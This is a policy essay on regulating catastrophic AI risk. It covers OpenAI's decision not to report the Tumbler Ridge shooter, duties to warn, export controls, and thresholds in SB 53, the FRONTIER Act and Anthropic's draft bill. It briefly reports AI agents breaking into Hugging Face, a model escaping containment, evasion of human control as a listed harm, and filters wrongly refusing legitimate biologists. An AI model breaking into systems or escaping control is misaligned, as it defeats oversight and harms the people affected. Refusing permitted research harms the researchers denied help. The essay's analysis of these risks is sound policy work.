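Human reviewers can improve these odds considerably. If each flag took 15 minutes to read, 100,000 of them would take 25,000 hours, or a year's work for about 13 people, which a large company could afford. If the reviewers passed on 90% of the plotters and cleared 99% of the innocent people, the police would still have to investigate 89 plotters and 1,000 innocent people, or about 11 innocent people for every plotter.

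The cost-ratio rule has disturbing results when applied to home searches. If each plotter would kill ten people, each death is valued at $13 million, and searching a plotter's home would stop him, then a search is worth up to $130,000 even when there is only a 0.1% chance that the resident is a plotter. A search might cost $5,000, so under the rule the police would search 100,000 innocent homes. No judge should sign those warrants, because a 0.1% chance falls far short of probable cause. The law protects people from such searches even though the searches might well save lives overall, but it protects companies much less strongly.

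### OpenAI and the Tumbler Ridge shooting

On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then herself. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account eight months earlier, after its automated systems flagged it. *OpenAI flagged, banned Canada mass shooting suspect months before attack* (Seal, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that over several days she had described scenarios involving gun violence. About a dozen employees debated the case, and some urged the company's leaders to alert the police.

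The Independent's *ChatGPT-maker OpenAI considered alerting Canadian police about school shooting suspect months ago* reports that OpenAI decided not to alert the police. The company referred users to the police only for an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others, and it had not identified credible or imminent planning.

The ban achieved little because Van Rootselaar had a second account, which OpenAI found only after her name became public. According to Mother Jones' *ChatGPT helped “sadistic” school shooter build 3D-printed weapons* (2026), she repeatedly talked to ChatGPT between June 2025 and February 2026 about building and using guns, and also discussed explosives and mass shootings.

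Two weeks after the attack, OpenAI wrote to Canadian ministers that it would refer the banned account to police if it discovered the account today. The letter, quoted in Global News' *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter would be flagged to police today*, said the company had made its criteria more flexible "several months ago", so that a user could be judged an imminent risk without having discussed the target, means and timing of an attack. OpenAI also promised direct contacts with the Canadian police and better detection of banned users who return.

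OpenAI has changed the evidence it requires more than the danger it looks for. The company's *Our commitment to community safety* (April 2026) still sets the test as "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". Trained staff read each flagged conversation in context and escalate the more serious cases for deeper investigation. Mental health experts help with the difficult ones.

"Several months ago" also suggests that OpenAI adopted the new criteria before the shooting, though it did not answer when Global News asked for the date. If so, it had a standard that called for reporting Van Rootselaar, but it apparently did not recheck the accounts it had already closed. CityNews' *Expert warns of incorrect flagging amid OpenAI standard review* (2026) reports that the government later asked OpenAI to review previously flagged cases. A law that lowers a referral threshold should specify whether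 companies must recheck old cases. Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister, complained in February that he had not seen a detailed plan for carrying out OpenAI's promises, according to BetaKit's *Evan Solomon will meet Sam Altman as OpenAI faces pressure*. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologized in April for not alerting the police (Futurism's *Too Little, Too Late*).

A referral might not have prevented the attack, because referrals help only if somebody acts on them. The police already knew Van Rootselaar from mental health calls. In Britain, Axel Rudakubana murdered three girls in Southport in 2024 after three referrals to Prevent, a government program against terrorism. LBC's *Police would be ‘inundated’ if YouTube reported all hate speech, inquiry hears* reports that an official inquiry found he "could and should have been" stopped.

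### A duty to warn for AI companies

On 21 September, British Columbia and the local school board sued OpenAI and Altman. *B.C. sues OpenAI* (Sharma, 2026) notes that the suit makes eight claims under California law and centers on a duty to warn that no court has applied to an AI company. *Tarasoff*, a California case, created the therapist's duty, which rests on a special relationship with the patient. Bryan Choi, a law professor quoted in TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI faces lawsuit after Tumbler Ridge shooter uses ChatGPT for tactical advice*, says that a chatbot has no such relationship with its user under current law. Chinmayi Sharma of Fordham University adds that therapists, unlike AI companies, are licensed and trained to assess threats.

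British Columbia's best answer is that OpenAI's staff read the conversations and debated whether the user was dangerous, which is closer to what a therapist does than to hosting. But if reading creates the duty, a company could avoid it by not reading. Justice Clark similarly feared that the duty would backfire for therapists by making their patients trust them less. A legislature could prevent companies from avoiding the duty by requiring some review and protecting those that refer people in good faith. The narrower duty of 1985 might not have helped in this case anyway, because it requires an identifiable victim, and the public accounts of the June 2025 conversations do not mention one.

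David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, wants one national reporting threshold for all companies. Ridder (2026), in *AI safety advocates say bill a good ‘first step’ on regulation*, reports that in June the Canadian government introduced Bill C-34, which would impose a "duty to act responsibly" on chatbot companies. According to CityNews' *Parliament to address AI safety, Carney says after Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT reports* (2026), the bill would require companies to reduce the risk of harmful content and have protocols for crises involving self-harm, suicide or violence. These requirements are not the same as a threshold for telling the police. If Parliament added one, it would also have to consider privacy. Department of Justice Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026) explains that a law authorizing a search must intrude on privacy no more than reasonably necessary.

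Bruno (2026), in *Who Will Make Online Safety More Than A Promise?*, argues that reporting every disturbing conversation would overwhelm the police, but that nobody can check a threshold a company keeps private. OpenAI has since disclosed a little more. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, points out that the company gave no earlier total to compare with the 200 and did not say how many referrals led to arrests. OpenAI has promised a fuller safety report in early 2027. Without a count of mistaken referrals, outsiders cannot tell whether the company is making too many referrals or too few.

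An earlier referral led to the arrest of a Brazilian farmer accused of discussing plans to kill his son and attack police officers. He spent 54 days in custody before being released with an electronic tag, and he denies guilt. His lawyer says investigators received only his messages, not ChatGPT's replies. If so, that is a serious fault, because the replies could show whether he was planning a crime or playing along with a story. Any reporting law should require the company to send the whole conversation.

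Companies report other crimes far more often. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 child safety reports in the first half of 2026, roughly 300 times as many per month. US law requires online services to report apparent child abuse images that they know about, and possessing such an image is already a crime, so the company does not have to predict what anyone will do. Even these reports can go wrong, and Kevin Leyton-Brown, a computer scientist quoted by CityNews, mentions parents who got into trouble over a photograph of their child in the bath.

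OpenAI's wording would work poorly for biological and chemical weapons because an attacker needs help long before the harm is near. A narrow reading of "imminent" would weaken the FRONTIER Act bill for the same reason. The customer in the earlier example, whom the police arrested on day 40, might not have met OpenAI's test a month before. For mass-casualty weapons, a better standard would be reasonable suspicion that the user is preparing an attack, however distant, as in the European rules on explosive ingredients. That suspicion should rest on specific facts and a human review. Fazl Barez, an Oxford researcher quoted by TechCentral.ie, warns that current technology cannot reliably tell a plotter from a novelist or a scientist studying dangerous pathogens, and that a credible threat emerges only from behavior over several sessions.

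### Secret data and bomb instructions

The Atomic Energy Act is the strictest American law on dangerous information. Its category of "restricted data" covers all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, and some data on nuclear materials, unless the government has removed it from the category. Data that fits the definition is restricted even if no official has classified it. Read literally, the definition would include a weapon design that a model worked out from public physics papers, though no court has ruled on this. American law has no comparable category for biology.

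In 1979 *The Progressive*, a political magazine in Wisconsin, planned to publish an article by Howard Morland on how hydrogen bombs work. Morland had pieced the design together from published sources, interviews and tours of weapons plants, without seeing any secret documents. The government asked Judge Robert Warren to stop publication. Warren doubted that the article would let anyone build a bomb at home, but thought it might help a country get one sooner. He granted a preliminary injunction in March, reasoning that wrongly allowing publication could contribute to a nuclear war, while wrongly banning it would infringe the magazine's freedom of speech.

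That September a newspaper in Madison printed a letter by Charles Hansen, an amateur researcher, which contained much of the same information. The government dropped the case the next day, before the appeals court had ruled, and the magazine published the article in November. *United States v. The Progressive* is weak authority for banning information because no higher court approved the injunction. It also shows how quickly a ban becomes useless once someone else publishes the information. A ban on a model whose weights are already on the internet has the same problem.

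Morland's method poses a problem for SB 53, which excludes information already publicly available in substantially similar form. If every piece of a design is public but nobody has assembled them, a company could claim the exclusion for each answer its model gives. The better view is that the assembled design is not yet public, and that assembling it is often the part that takes an expert.

Section 842(p) of title 18 of the US Code makes it a crime to teach someone to make or use an explosive, a destructive device or a weapon of mass destruction, or to distribute information on how to do so. It applies only if the person sharing the information intends it to be used for a federal crime of violence or knows that the recipient is planning one. The maximum sentence is 20 years. A chemistry teacher or novelist who explains how an explosive works out of interest commits no crime under this section,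 even if someone later misuses the explanation.

A developer will rarely have the required intent, and it normally doesn't know what any one of its millions of users is planning. That could change once a reviewer reads a conversation and concludes that the user is preparing a bombing. If the company then left the account open and the model kept helping the user, prosecutors could argue that the company was knowingly distributing the information. No court has tested this argument against an AI company. The law gives companies a good reason to close such accounts but, like a duty to warn, it also gives them a reason not to review conversations.

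### When export rules hamper safety tests

Export law restricts information even when no one intends harm, and this can hinder the tests that would reveal a dangerous model. Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel (2025), in *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity*, explain that many leading biosecurity experts are foreign nationals. Under the deemed-export rule, sharing certain confidential results with a British colleague in California can count as an export to Britain.

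The Commerce Department's rules cover technology for producing listed pathogens and toxins, but often require no license to share it with people from the 43 members of the Australia Group, an alliance against chemical and biological weapons. The State Department's rules on military technology are stricter and require authorization to share it with almost any foreigner. Both exclude public information, but a company's confidential test results usually don't count as public, and a model may combine public facts into something new.

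Getting a first license can take a month or more, according to Bloomfield and colleagues, while companies want to finish testing in weeks. If our California laboratory asked on day 0 for permission to show its worrying result to a foreign virologist, the answer might not come until day 30, nine days after the planned release. The laboratory could wait, leave her out and have a worse evaluation, or show her the result and risk a penalty.

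Another rule forbids Americans from giving any support that they know "may assist or benefit" the making of biological weapons. Bloomfield and colleagues think that honest safety testing should not count as such support, but the Commerce Department had given no explicit guidance when they wrote in December 2025. A researcher who gets a model to describe a dangerous procedure might therefore reasonably worry about breaking the rule. In October 2025, OpenAI had asked the White House for a general authorization covering tests for all four types of CBRN weapon.

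These export controls also give developers a reason to test carefully before releasing a model, because a developer might be responsible for an illegal export if its public model gave controlled biological information to foreign users. Bloomfield and colleagues therefore want to keep the controls and add a narrow exception for approved organizations that screen their staff, keep records officials can inspect and undergo regular audits. They also ask for guaranteed response times on license requests. Their proposal seems right, since it would remove the obstacle to testing without letting a company publish whatever the tests produced.

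### How much protection a model deserves

Red flag laws are the best guide to the procedure for halting a model, but not to how much proof to require. Florida requires clear and convincing evidence because a citizen is losing a constitutional right, and the Supreme Court required it in *Addington* because a patient was losing his freedom. A developer mainly loses sales, which a government could repay if it suspended a model by mistake, whereas it could not give an innocent man back 54 days.

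The Supreme Court has long let officials act against businesses before giving them a hearing. In *Ewing v. Mytinger & Casselberry* (1950), it allowed food and drug officials to seize shipments of a vitamin supplement on probable cause, because the company could contest the seizures in court later. But that hearing must be prompt. In *Barry v. Barchi* (1979), New York had suspended a racehorse trainer for 15 days after a horse failed a drug test. The Court accepted the suspension but found the law unconstitutional because it did not guarantee a prompt hearing. A developer could make the same objection to the FRONTIER Act bill, under which the Secretary of Commerce could take 30 days to hold a hearing and decide.

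The government could respond by citing *FDIC v. Mallen* (1988), in which the Court allowed regulators to make a suspended bank president wait up to 90 days for a decision, partly because a grand jury had already indicted him. A referral from a licensed evaluator could similarly justify a longer wait in an AI case. If there is no independent finding, Congress would do better to follow Florida and require a hearing within 14 days. A preponderance of the evidence would be enough for a final order that costs a company only money.

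The threshold can also be lower for models than for people because there are far fewer models, so testing them produces fewer false alarms. If 15 developers released a total of 60 models a year, a test that wrongly flagged a tenth of the safe ones would produce at most six false alarms, and each company would have the data and lawyers to respond. At a single company with 100 million users, a test that wrongly flagged one user in a thousand would produce 100,000 false alarms, mostly about people who might never learn that anyone had read their conversations.

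A company should therefore have to report its own model on much weaker evidence than it needs to report a user. If it cannot rule out that the model gives serious help with a weapon, filing a confidential notice does the company little harm and accuses nobody. Reporting a user can lead to a search or an arrest, and a mistake harms the user while hardly affecting the company. The penalties should reflect this, because a large fine for every missed plotter, with no penalty for careless accusations, would encourage companies to send the police far too many names.

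## Whether a weapons exception can be kept narrow

Weapons rules for AI accept weaker proof than most regulation because the feared harm is so large. Officials could stretch this exception and use powers meant for mass-casualty weapons against ordinary risks such as fraud or minor hacking. Lawmakers can set limits to prevent this, but many of those limits also make it more likely that no real case will qualify.

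Europe's duty to report AI incidents may already be going unused. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, from the Institute for Law & AI, notes that OpenAI did not report an incident involving RubyGems, a service that distributes code written in the Ruby programming language. The institute thinks this may be partly because the scope of the duty is unclear.

### What counts as dangerous help

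California's SB 53 covers "expert-level assistance" with a CBRN weapon. The proposed FRONTIER Act covers "assistance that is not publicly available" and adds cyber weapons. An amendment that Representative Bob Latta filed with the House Rules Committee (2026) in June would define a security risk partly as the potential for AI to "substantially facilitate" a CBRN or offensive cyber weapon. Press reports describe Anthropic's draft AEGIS Act as limiting the source and size of the risk but not the quality of the help.

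These words give different results for three kinds of help a model might give: restating public facts clearly, telling a user what probably went wrong in a failed step they describe, and combining scattered public facts into a plan that nobody has published. The table assumes that the help could contribute to an attack with more than 50 victims.

| Text | Restating public facts | Troubleshooting | Combining facts into a new plan |
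|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Excluded | Covered if the help is as good as an expert's | Probably covered |
| FRONTIER Act bill | Excluded | Covered, even if the help is mediocre | Covered |
| Latta's amendment | Usually not covered | Covered if it makes a large difference | Covered if it makes a large difference |
| Anthropic's draft | Probably not covered | Covered for biological weapons but not chemical ones | Covered for biological weapons but not chemical ones |

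Troubleshooting is the hardest case to classify, and it may matter most to beginners, who often get stuck. Under SB 53, a developer could argue that advice any good technician would give is not "expert-level", or that every tip appears in some manual. The FRONTIER Act bill avoids the argument about expertise, but read literally it covers nearly all tailored advice, including bad advice, because hardly anyone publishes an answer to one person's failed experiment. A court could instead treat help as publicly available if the user could have got it by asking on a forum or hiring a tutor, which would leave much troubleshooting outside the bill.

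Latta's wording is the closest to uplift because it concerns how much difference the model makes. The trial by Gupta and colleagues showed that a model can give expert-quality instructions without materially improving people's plans. "Substantially facilitate" would therefore produce fewer false alarms than "expert-level", but proving it would take a much larger trial. The amendment partly makes up for this by covering the "potential" for such help, which a smaller trial might show.

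The FRONTIER Act bill does not define "cyber weapon". Security firms routinely write code to break into their clients' systems with permission and find weaknesses before criminals do. The same code would be a weapon in a criminal's hands, so the term could cover much of this work. The minimum of 50 victims or $1 billion in damage excludes most of it, but not a tool that exploits a flaw in software that millions of companies use.

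### How the lists have changed since 2023

It is tempting to think that lawmakers began with CBRN weapons and gradually added cyberattacks, autonomous crime and loss of control. The texts show a less tidy history:

| Text | Listed harms | Minimum size |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (October 2023) | Help for non-experts with CBRN weapons; powerful cyber operations; evading human control by deception | None |
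| SB 1047 (vetoed September 2024) | CBRN weapons; cyberattacks on critical infrastructure; crimes by a model acting with limited oversight; other harms of comparable severity | Mass casualties or, except for CBRN weapons, $500 million in damage |
| SB 53 (September 2025) | Help with CBRN weapons; cyberattacks and four other crimes by a model acting without meaningful oversight; evading control | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage |
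| FRONTIER Act bill (July 2026) | As in SB 53, plus help with cyber weapons | As in SB 53 |
| Anthropic's draft (October 2026) | Biological weapons; cyberattacks; evading control | As in SB 53 |

Opponents of SB 53 feared that it would lead to much heavier rules. *How California's AI safety proposal could pose more risks* (Albergotti, 2025) reports that OpenAI warned legislators against creating the "CEQA of AI innovation". CEQA, California's 1970 environmental review law, seemed only to require public agencies to study the effects of their own projects, but in 1972 the state's Supreme Court extended it to private projects that need a government permit. Opponents of new housing have used it in court ever since, and in 2025 the legislature had to exempt most housing built inside cities.

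The comparison is somewhat persuasive. The proposed FRONTIER Act drops the word "expert-level" and adds a fifth type of weapon. New York's legislature first passed a minimum of 100 deaths or serious injuries, but the state now uses California's lower figure.

But lawmakers may well have been responding to events. SB 53 covers a cyberattack only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight, so a criminal who directs a model step by step falls outside the clause. That gap became much more worrying in 2026, when Anthropic announced how well Claude Mythos could find and exploit software flaws. LawAI reports that Representative Lori Trahan cited this announcement as her reason for backing the discussion draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act. The bill also counts loss of control as an incident even if nobody is hurt, which makes sense after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July.

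The table is also evidence against a steady drift toward broader definitions. Cyberattacks and evasion of human control were already on the federal list in 2023. California then removed SB 1047's catch-all clause for "other" grave harms, doubled the damage threshold, and limited the autonomous conduct covered to cyberattacks, murder, assault, extortion and theft.

Some newer proposals are narrower still. Anthropic's June framework had four categories of risk, and Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* explains why the company chose them. Its October draft omits one of them, automated AI research. According to Semafor, Senator Ted Cruz said he, Amy Klobuchar and John Thune were working on a bill about "biological or nuclear threats", a much shorter list than California's.

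The powers attached to the list have grown much more than the list has, from reports in 2023 to the emergency orders in the FRONTIER Act bill. The definition needs more careful drafting than it did in 2025, because a vague word that creates some paperwork for a company under SB 53 could cost it billions of dollars in sales under the federal bill.

### Exceptions that spread

A law can cover much more than its label suggests. Section 2332a of title 18, a federal criminal statute, punishes the use of a "weapon of mass destruction" with up to life in prison, or death if someone is killed. Its definition includes biological, chemical and radiological weapons, but also any "destructive device", a term from gun law that covers ordinary bombs, grenades and many rockets. A jury convicted Dzhokhar Tsarnaev under this section for the pressure-cooker bombs that killed three people at the 2013 Boston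 Marathon. In 2013, prosecutors also charged Eric Harroun, an American army veteran, with conspiring to use a weapon of mass destruction because he had fought with a rocket-propelled grenade in Syria. He later pleaded guilty to a lesser offense.

Congress wrote this law broadly in 1994; prosecutors did not stretch it. Its name misleads people who haven't read the definition. The breadth did fairly little damage because setting off a bomb was already a serious crime. Most of the AI texts avoid this problem because they require a minimum number of victims or amount of damage and leave out explosives. Representative Nathaniel Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act is the exception because it includes explosive weapons and requires only that the danger could be serious. Under it, a developer might have to report a model's ability to help with a pipe bomb.

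Officials presented the USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 as a law against terrorism, but its section 213 let investigators in any criminal case search a home and delay telling the owner. Of 11,129 requests for such searches in the 2013 fiscal year, only 51 concerned terrorism, and most concerned drugs. As with section 2332a, the text allowed this wider use from the start.

Section 215 of the USA PATRIOT Act let the FBI obtain business records only if they were "relevant" to an authorized investigation. A secret court accepted the government's argument that nearly all Americans' telephone records were relevant, and the public learned of this only when Edward Snowden leaked documents in 2013. A federal appeals court ruled in 2015 that the statute did not authorize this bulk collection. Officials were able to use such a broad reading of "relevant" for years because few people knew about it.

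Since 1996 American banks have had to report many transactions of $5,000 or more if they know, suspect or have "reason to suspect" that the money is connected to a crime. Banks filed about 81,000 reports in 1997. FinCEN, the Treasury office that collects them, received about 4.6 million in the 2023 fiscal year, or over 12,000 a day. Part of the increase came from rules that extended the duty to casinos, brokers and money transmitters. But banks also have reason to file too often, because regulators can fine them heavily for a missed report and rarely punish an unnecessary one.

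It is hard to say how many of these reports anyone uses. The Bank Policy Institute, which lobbies for large banks, surveyed 19 of them around 2017 and found that investigators had followed up on a median of 4% of their reports. That figure understates the reports' value, because investigators can search the database without contacting the bank. The tax agency's criminal investigators have said that in more than 80% of the cases they recommend for prosecution, the main suspect appears in a report filed under the bank secrecy law. That share includes routine reports of large cash payments, so it overstates the value of reports about suspicious activity.

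For AI, the banks' experience is a warning mainly about reports on users, since only a few companies would file reports on models.

### Lists, minimum sizes and public information

A closed list stops officials from adding new harms on their own. Under California's SB 53, only the legislature can change the list. Starting in 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update three of the law's definitions, all of which concern who is covered, according to the text that AGORA reproduces. The department has no such duty to review the list of harms.

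A closed list can leave out something important. Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) criticizes Anthropic's draft for omitting AI-powered fraud. SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act bill include "theft by false pretense", but only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight and one incident costs more than $1 billion, so almost no scam would qualify. That seems right, because fraud leaves victims and bank records behind, and officials therefore have little need for a special rule that accepts weak proof. The draft's omission of chemical weapons is much harder to defend. In 1995 a Japanese cult released sarin, a nerve agent, on the Tokyo subway, killing more than a dozen people and injuring thousands.

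Requiring more than 50 deaths or serious injuries keeps most accidents and crimes out of these laws, but it also excludes a series of smaller attacks. If a model helped 40 unconnected people kill 30 victims each, 1,200 people would die, a loss of $15.6 billion at $13 million per death, yet no single attack would meet the threshold. SB 1047 partly dealt with this by adding up the harm from "multiple related incidents" of cyberattack. A future law could add up the harm from all attacks that relied on the same weakness in the same model.

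A minimum size works better for incidents than for forecasts, because officials can count the victims after an attack but can only estimate them beforehand. An official who wants to act can nearly always imagine a version of the attack with more than 50 victims. Suppose analysts believe that a plot has a 90% chance of hurting nobody, a 9% chance of hurting up to 50 people and a 1% chance of hurting more. A Secretary of Commerce could truthfully say that the plot poses a risk to more than 50 people, and the main obstacle would be the undefined word "material". Congress could keep such a small chance from qualifying by also setting a minimum probability.

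Inflation will also lower the damage threshold in real terms unless legislators adjust it. At 3% a year, $1 billion in 20 years will be worth about $554 million in today's money. Congress and the Treasury have never raised the $5,000 threshold for bank reports, so it now covers much smaller transactions, in real terms, than it did in 1996.

The exclusion for public information in SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act bill protects a developer whose model recites a textbook, but it could unintentionally expand to cover answers that models produced. If someone posts a chatbot's dangerous answer on a public forum, the forum is arguably a source other than a foundation model, so every developer could then claim that the answer is public. A legislature could prevent this by not counting material that a model originally produced as public, although nobody could reliably trace the origin of every post.

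### Expiry dates, proof and who decides

Expiry dates, such as those the FRONTIER Act bill sets for emergency orders, make officials justify a restriction again, but renewal can become routine. Congress gave section 215 of the Patriot Act an expiry date and extended it several times while the telephone records program run under it was secret, so most people did not know what they might have objected to. An expiry date is much more useful if officials also have to publish how they used the power.

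A heavy burden of proof is the strongest protection against a weapons exception spreading to other cases, but it is also the most likely reason the exception would go unused. *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes a harsh reading of Anthropic's draft by Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode. According to Calvin, the government would have to show in detail that no alternative could prevent an imminent catastrophe, and the judge would not defer to the government's view. The judge would also have to consider how a halt would harm the developer and others, but would not be told to consider the harm of leaving the model available. Calvin thinks this would make it harder to stop a dangerous model than it is under existing law.

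Weighing the cost of a halt is sensible, and the cost-ratio rule requires it, but a judge should clearly have to weigh the risk of not halting too. Anthropic has accepted part of the criticism. Anthony Cimino, who leads its work with the federal government, wrote in a statement reproduced in thezvi's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that the bar "can't be so high that the power never gets used".

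What the government has to prove also matters. If it must show that a catastrophe will probably happen, hardly any real case would qualify, because the probability would have to exceed 50%. Yet a $5 billion suspension is worthwhile against a $1 trillion harm that has a 0.5% chance of happening. If the government must instead show that the model can probably give a certain kind of help and that its filters probably fail to block it, experts can test both claims within weeks. A law could therefore require fairly strong proof of both claims while accepting uncertainty about whether an attacker will use the model. This would stop officials from acting on a mere rumor without making them wait for an attack.

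The FRONTIER Act bill and Anthropic's draft both give one department the power to seek or order a halt. This prevents agencies from making conflicting demands and lets the public know whom to blame. But an official who dislikes a company can abuse the power, and one who owes the industry favors can decline to use it. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI says weakening emergency powers might make sense if one didn't trust the executive branch to use them responsibly. A court hearing within days would address that concern more directly and leave the power strong enough to use.

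Having a single decision-maker would also leave other agencies with some power. CNA reports that Anthropic's draft would bar other agencies from suspending a model, but Cimino said it would not replace the government's export controls or other national security powers. If so, the Commerce Department could still send a letter like the one it sent Anthropic in June, without going to a judge.

The draft might affect the states more than the rest of the federal government. Calvin believes one clause would stop states from halting a model even to protect their citizens from an imminent catastrophe. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that Anthropic called its wording on state laws "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. If the states kept some power, a governor could act when a federal official refused to, but a developer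 could also face 50 different interpretations of the same danger.

Publishing orders would make it much harder for officials to stretch the meaning of a word in secret, as they did with "relevant". The government would have to leave out technical details that could help an attacker, but it could still state the type of weapon, how strong it judged the evidence to be and which clause of the law it relied on.

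Reports to Congress are a weaker check because members may not read them or may share the official's views. The proposed FRONTIER Act would require the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to report each year, starting by January 2028, on the critical safety incidents the office had reviewed. The House's printed text requires only combined and anonymous information. A table showing how often officials had relied on each listed harm would be more useful. If nearly every order concerned cyber weapons and none concerned biological ones, Congress could see that officials were using a law defended mainly as protection against pandemics almost entirely for cyber weapons.

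### Costs to biologists and open models

After the 2001 anthrax letters, Congress tightened the rules for laboratories that handle the most dangerous organisms and toxins. In 2010 Beatrice Dias and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University compared research papers from before and after the change. The number of papers and researchers grew, because the government had also greatly increased funding. But each paper on anthrax or Ebola cost roughly two to five times as much as before. Some of that increase may have come from the rapid growth in funding. Still, the finding shows that a rule aimed at a few attackers can make defensive research considerably more expensive, though an extra safety measure can be worth paying for.

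AI rules could affect many more people, because a company can't easily tell a vaccine researcher from an attacker who asks the same question. If the definition is broad, the company has a reason to filter all borderline questions. Suppose 200,000 biologists each ask a model ten questions a day, and its filters wrongly refuse 1% of them. That is 20,000 wrongful refusals a day. Most would waste only a few minutes, but researchers who work on dangerous pathogens would be refused far more often than the others. Vetted access for known laboratories, such as Anthropic offers for Mythos 5, helps large institutions more than it helps a student or a small laboratory in a poor country.

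Broad rules are even harder on developers who publish their models' weights, because they lose control of a model once people download it. If a law held them responsible for help a user got after removing the model's filters, many would probably stop publishing their most capable models. That would be a big loss for researchers who need to run a model on their own computers, for example to keep patients' data private.

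*When AI Safety Becomes a Competitive Moat* argues that a government check before release burdens cheap rivals and so protects the profits of expensive models, whatever the motives behind it. It adds that such a check works only if access to the model is scarce and controllable, which it considers no longer true of hacking ability. The commercial concern is a good reason to be suspicious of rules that a leading company drafts. But the essay accepts that a model could give someone with modest resources the missing ability to carry out a biological attack, and that punishing him afterward would be too late. The scarcity argument is also weaker for biology while the most capable models remain behind companies' filters. The argument supports a narrow rule for open models, based on tests of what they add to existing ones, more than no rule at all.

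### Is a minimum of 50 victims too high?

Many safety advocates think these laws are already too narrow. Mother Jones objects that Anthropic's draft would not let the government block a model that seemed likely to kill only a few people. In thezvi's view, the thresholds of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage were always a compromise with industry, and the Hugging Face break-in shows how badly they work. It met neither threshold, yet any reasonable person would want the company to report it.

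The law firm Baker Botts supports part of this criticism. It noted in November that no incident disclosed by the leading AI companies had caused more than $1 billion in damage or widespread deaths. A power that could be used only after harm on that scale would never have applied, despite the alarming events of 2026.

Anthropic defends the figures by saying that it took them from California law and that they do not limit a company's liability or the government's other tools. Cimino nonetheless conceded that it was "probably time to re-evaluate thresholds". He also pointed out that the draft requires a report when a model breaks out of containment and gains access to outside systems, much as the FRONTIER Act bill does for loss of control. So thezvi's example is a strong objection to SB 53's reporting rule but a weaker one to those in the two federal texts.

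Another approach is to remove the death toll from the threshold for reports. A July text from the U.S. Senate (2026) defines an AI safety incident partly as an event that "materially increases the risk" that a system's operation will lead to a situation in which human life is at stake. This definition would cover near misses that current state laws do not. It could also cover many minor faults, such as an error in a hospital's scheduling software, unless regulators limited it to certain models or types of danger.

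The cost-ratio rule suggests that both sides are partly right. Ten deaths are valued at $130 million. Even if only one report in a hundred led to action that prevented them, a $100,000 report would be worthwhile once the probability of the attack exceeded about 8%. A minimum of 50 victims is therefore too high for a reporting rule. But 50 deaths are valued at $650 million, so a $5 billion suspension would cost more than it saved even if the attack were certain. On these figures, a suspension would have to prevent about 385 deaths to be worthwhile.

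Few people would want an official to decide by that arithmetic alone, and most would expect the government to stop a model that was certain to help kill 50 people. But the government could usually prevent those deaths without suspending the whole model. A $50 million filter that prevented them would be worthwhile if the attack had about an 8% chance of happening, and closing one plotter's account costs almost nothing. A legislature could therefore require reports with no minimum number of victims, let officials order better safeguards when a smaller attack is plausible, and keep a high minimum number of victims for orders that take a model away from everyone.
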